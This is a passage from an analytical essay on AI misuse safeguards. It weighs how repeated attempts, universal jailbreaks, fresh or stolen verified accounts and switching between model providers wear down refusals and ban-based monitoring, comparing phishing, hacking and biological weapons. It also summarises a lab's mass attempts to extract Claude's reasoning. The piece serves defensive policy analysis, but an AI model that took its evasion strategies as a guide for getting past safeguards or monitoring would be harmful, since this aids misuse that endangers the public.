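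All of these figures assume that the tries are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the odds of the next. This is reasonable for identical requests in new sessions if the model's answers vary by chance, as Grok's did in the Reuters test, but wrong if a safeguard always blocks some requests. Suppose that half of all users want something the safeguard always blocks, while the other half have a 2% pass rate. The average pass rate is still 1%, but the average chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls from 63% to 43%.

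Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Nearly all of them failed, but the lab then used the few techniques that had worked in a much larger campaign. Once the lab had learned that a technique worked, the overall success rate in the test was no longer a useful guide to its chances.

Bans aren't independent either, because a company that links a new account to an old one can ban it sooner, and a user who learns what led to the first ban can avoid doing it again. Identity checks make new accounts more expensive but not impossible to get. One criminal in Anthropic's report ran a system that opened and verified accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, then stored them for later use. The criminal also tricked victims into completing real identity checks and took over the verified sessions.

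### When an attacker needs many answers

A scammer may need only one good email, but Greenblatt assumes that people without expertise would need at least hundreds of answers to make a biological weapon, which makes bans far more effective. His simplified example uses 100 harmful requests. If monitoring has just a 5% chance of catching each one, there is a 99.4% chance that the company will catch the user before they finish.

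This result depends on several assumptions. If ten very good answers were enough, the same monitoring would catch the user only 40% of the time. Greenblatt admits that this could be a crux, though he doubts that so few answers would help much. The result also assumes that bans last. A person who could resume the work under a new name after each ban would get through all 100 requests with about six accounts on average. His plan therefore includes passport checks and criminal prosecution, but an FBI referral is unlikely to deter a scientist in a state laboratory abroad.

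He also considers the objection that many people might try. With 200 independent attackers, there is about a 70% chance that at least one would finish undetected. He answers that the company would have to shut down the service or greatly strengthen its monitoring if more than three FBI investigations into suspected weapons work were open at once. That rule seems sensible, but it works only if the company notices the early attempts.

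The calculation explains how the same safeguards can be poor against phishing and good against a long project. The protection may be weaker against a universal jailbreak, because one that works on the first request will probably work on the next 99. The attacker then has to get past refusals only once, which leaves monitoring across the whole project as the main obstacle.

### Why rates from fraud don't transfer

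Even when the same safeguard covers two kinds of misuse, an equal failure rate can matter far more for one than for the other. Stopping 99% of scams would be a great success, but if 200 groups seriously tried to cause a catastrophe, the same rate would let two through.

Redwood Research makes a similar comparison with hacking. Criminals already employ thousands of hackers, so AI would do damage mainly by making their work cheaper. Greenblatt guesses that a company could keep the damage below $100 million by holding harmful hacking requests under 100,000. In biology, he guesses, a few hundred could be too many. Today's hacking agents do much more of the work than he assumed, so 100,000 may be far too high, but the limit for biology is still lower than the limit for hacking.

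Companies also learn little from rare attempts. They see enough fraud to notice when a safeguard stops working, but years could pass without a serious biological attempt, whether or not the safeguard against it worked. The Baker panel warned of this at refineries, where a long period without an accident can make people "forget to be afraid".

Companies can partly compensate with stricter safeguards, though these also block more legitimate requests. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* points out that a blunt restriction on violent content would also stop people from writing or analyzing fiction, but argues that such losses may be justified when the possible harm is severe. Anthropic accepted them for biology when it launched Fable. It could hardly do the same for persuasive letters, so fraudulent requests will probably always get through more often than dangerous biology requests.

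The expertise and physical work that some attacks require also help defenders. Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a failed safeguard is less likely to lead to harm in biology than in phishing. Hacking has few physical steps and is closer to fraud in this respect, so scams should be a better guide to hacking than to biological attacks.

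A lack of expertise may not always protect against misuse. A commenter on a cross-posted copy of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* agrees that layered safeguards are the best short-term answer but asks what happens when models surpass human experts in fields related to weapons. Such a model could help people who are already experts, who would need fewer answers from it than beginners would.

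### Displacement and the limits of one company's safeguards

A refusal prevents harm only if the user gives up or has to settle for something worse. If another model is just as useful and has weaker safeguards, the first company's safeguard does little more than delay the user. The safeguard's value so depends on how much more useful the company's model is than the best alternative the user can reach.

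Safeguards against phishing make almost no difference, because scammers can switch to small, downloadable models that write usable emails. Safeguards can make a large difference in advanced biology, where only a few models have the relevant abilities. The bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave limited help. A company can therefore protect well against catastrophic misuse while doing almost nothing to reduce the total number of scams. The reverse can happen if a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

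Switching companies has the same effect as opening new accounts. A user who tries one account at each of five companies, with the same 1% and 5% as before, has the same 60% chance of success. Each company would see at most one ban and might conclude that its enforcement was working. Some offenders already combine models. According to Anthropic, a Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defenses had also connected the software to a second model on an internal network. The software would therefore still have had a model if it had lost access to Claude.

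Open-weight models are the hardest case because a company loses many of its means of control once people can download a model, as *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* observes. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that this worked well in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

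Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that keeping dangerous abilities from spreading should not be the main goal, especially over periods longer than a couple of years. She doesn't reject such controls as part of a broader strategy. Delaying their spread can be valuable if others use the time, for instance to repair vulnerable software or prepare for a pandemic, but for ordinary phishing the delay is already over.

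Companies can reduce displacement among hosted models by cooperating. Anthropic shared its findings about the biology platform with the other AI labs affected, which gave them a chance to ban the same people. Such sharing would make the five-company calculation too pessimistic, because a ban at one company would make a ban at the next more likely. It would not help against a model running on the user's own computer.
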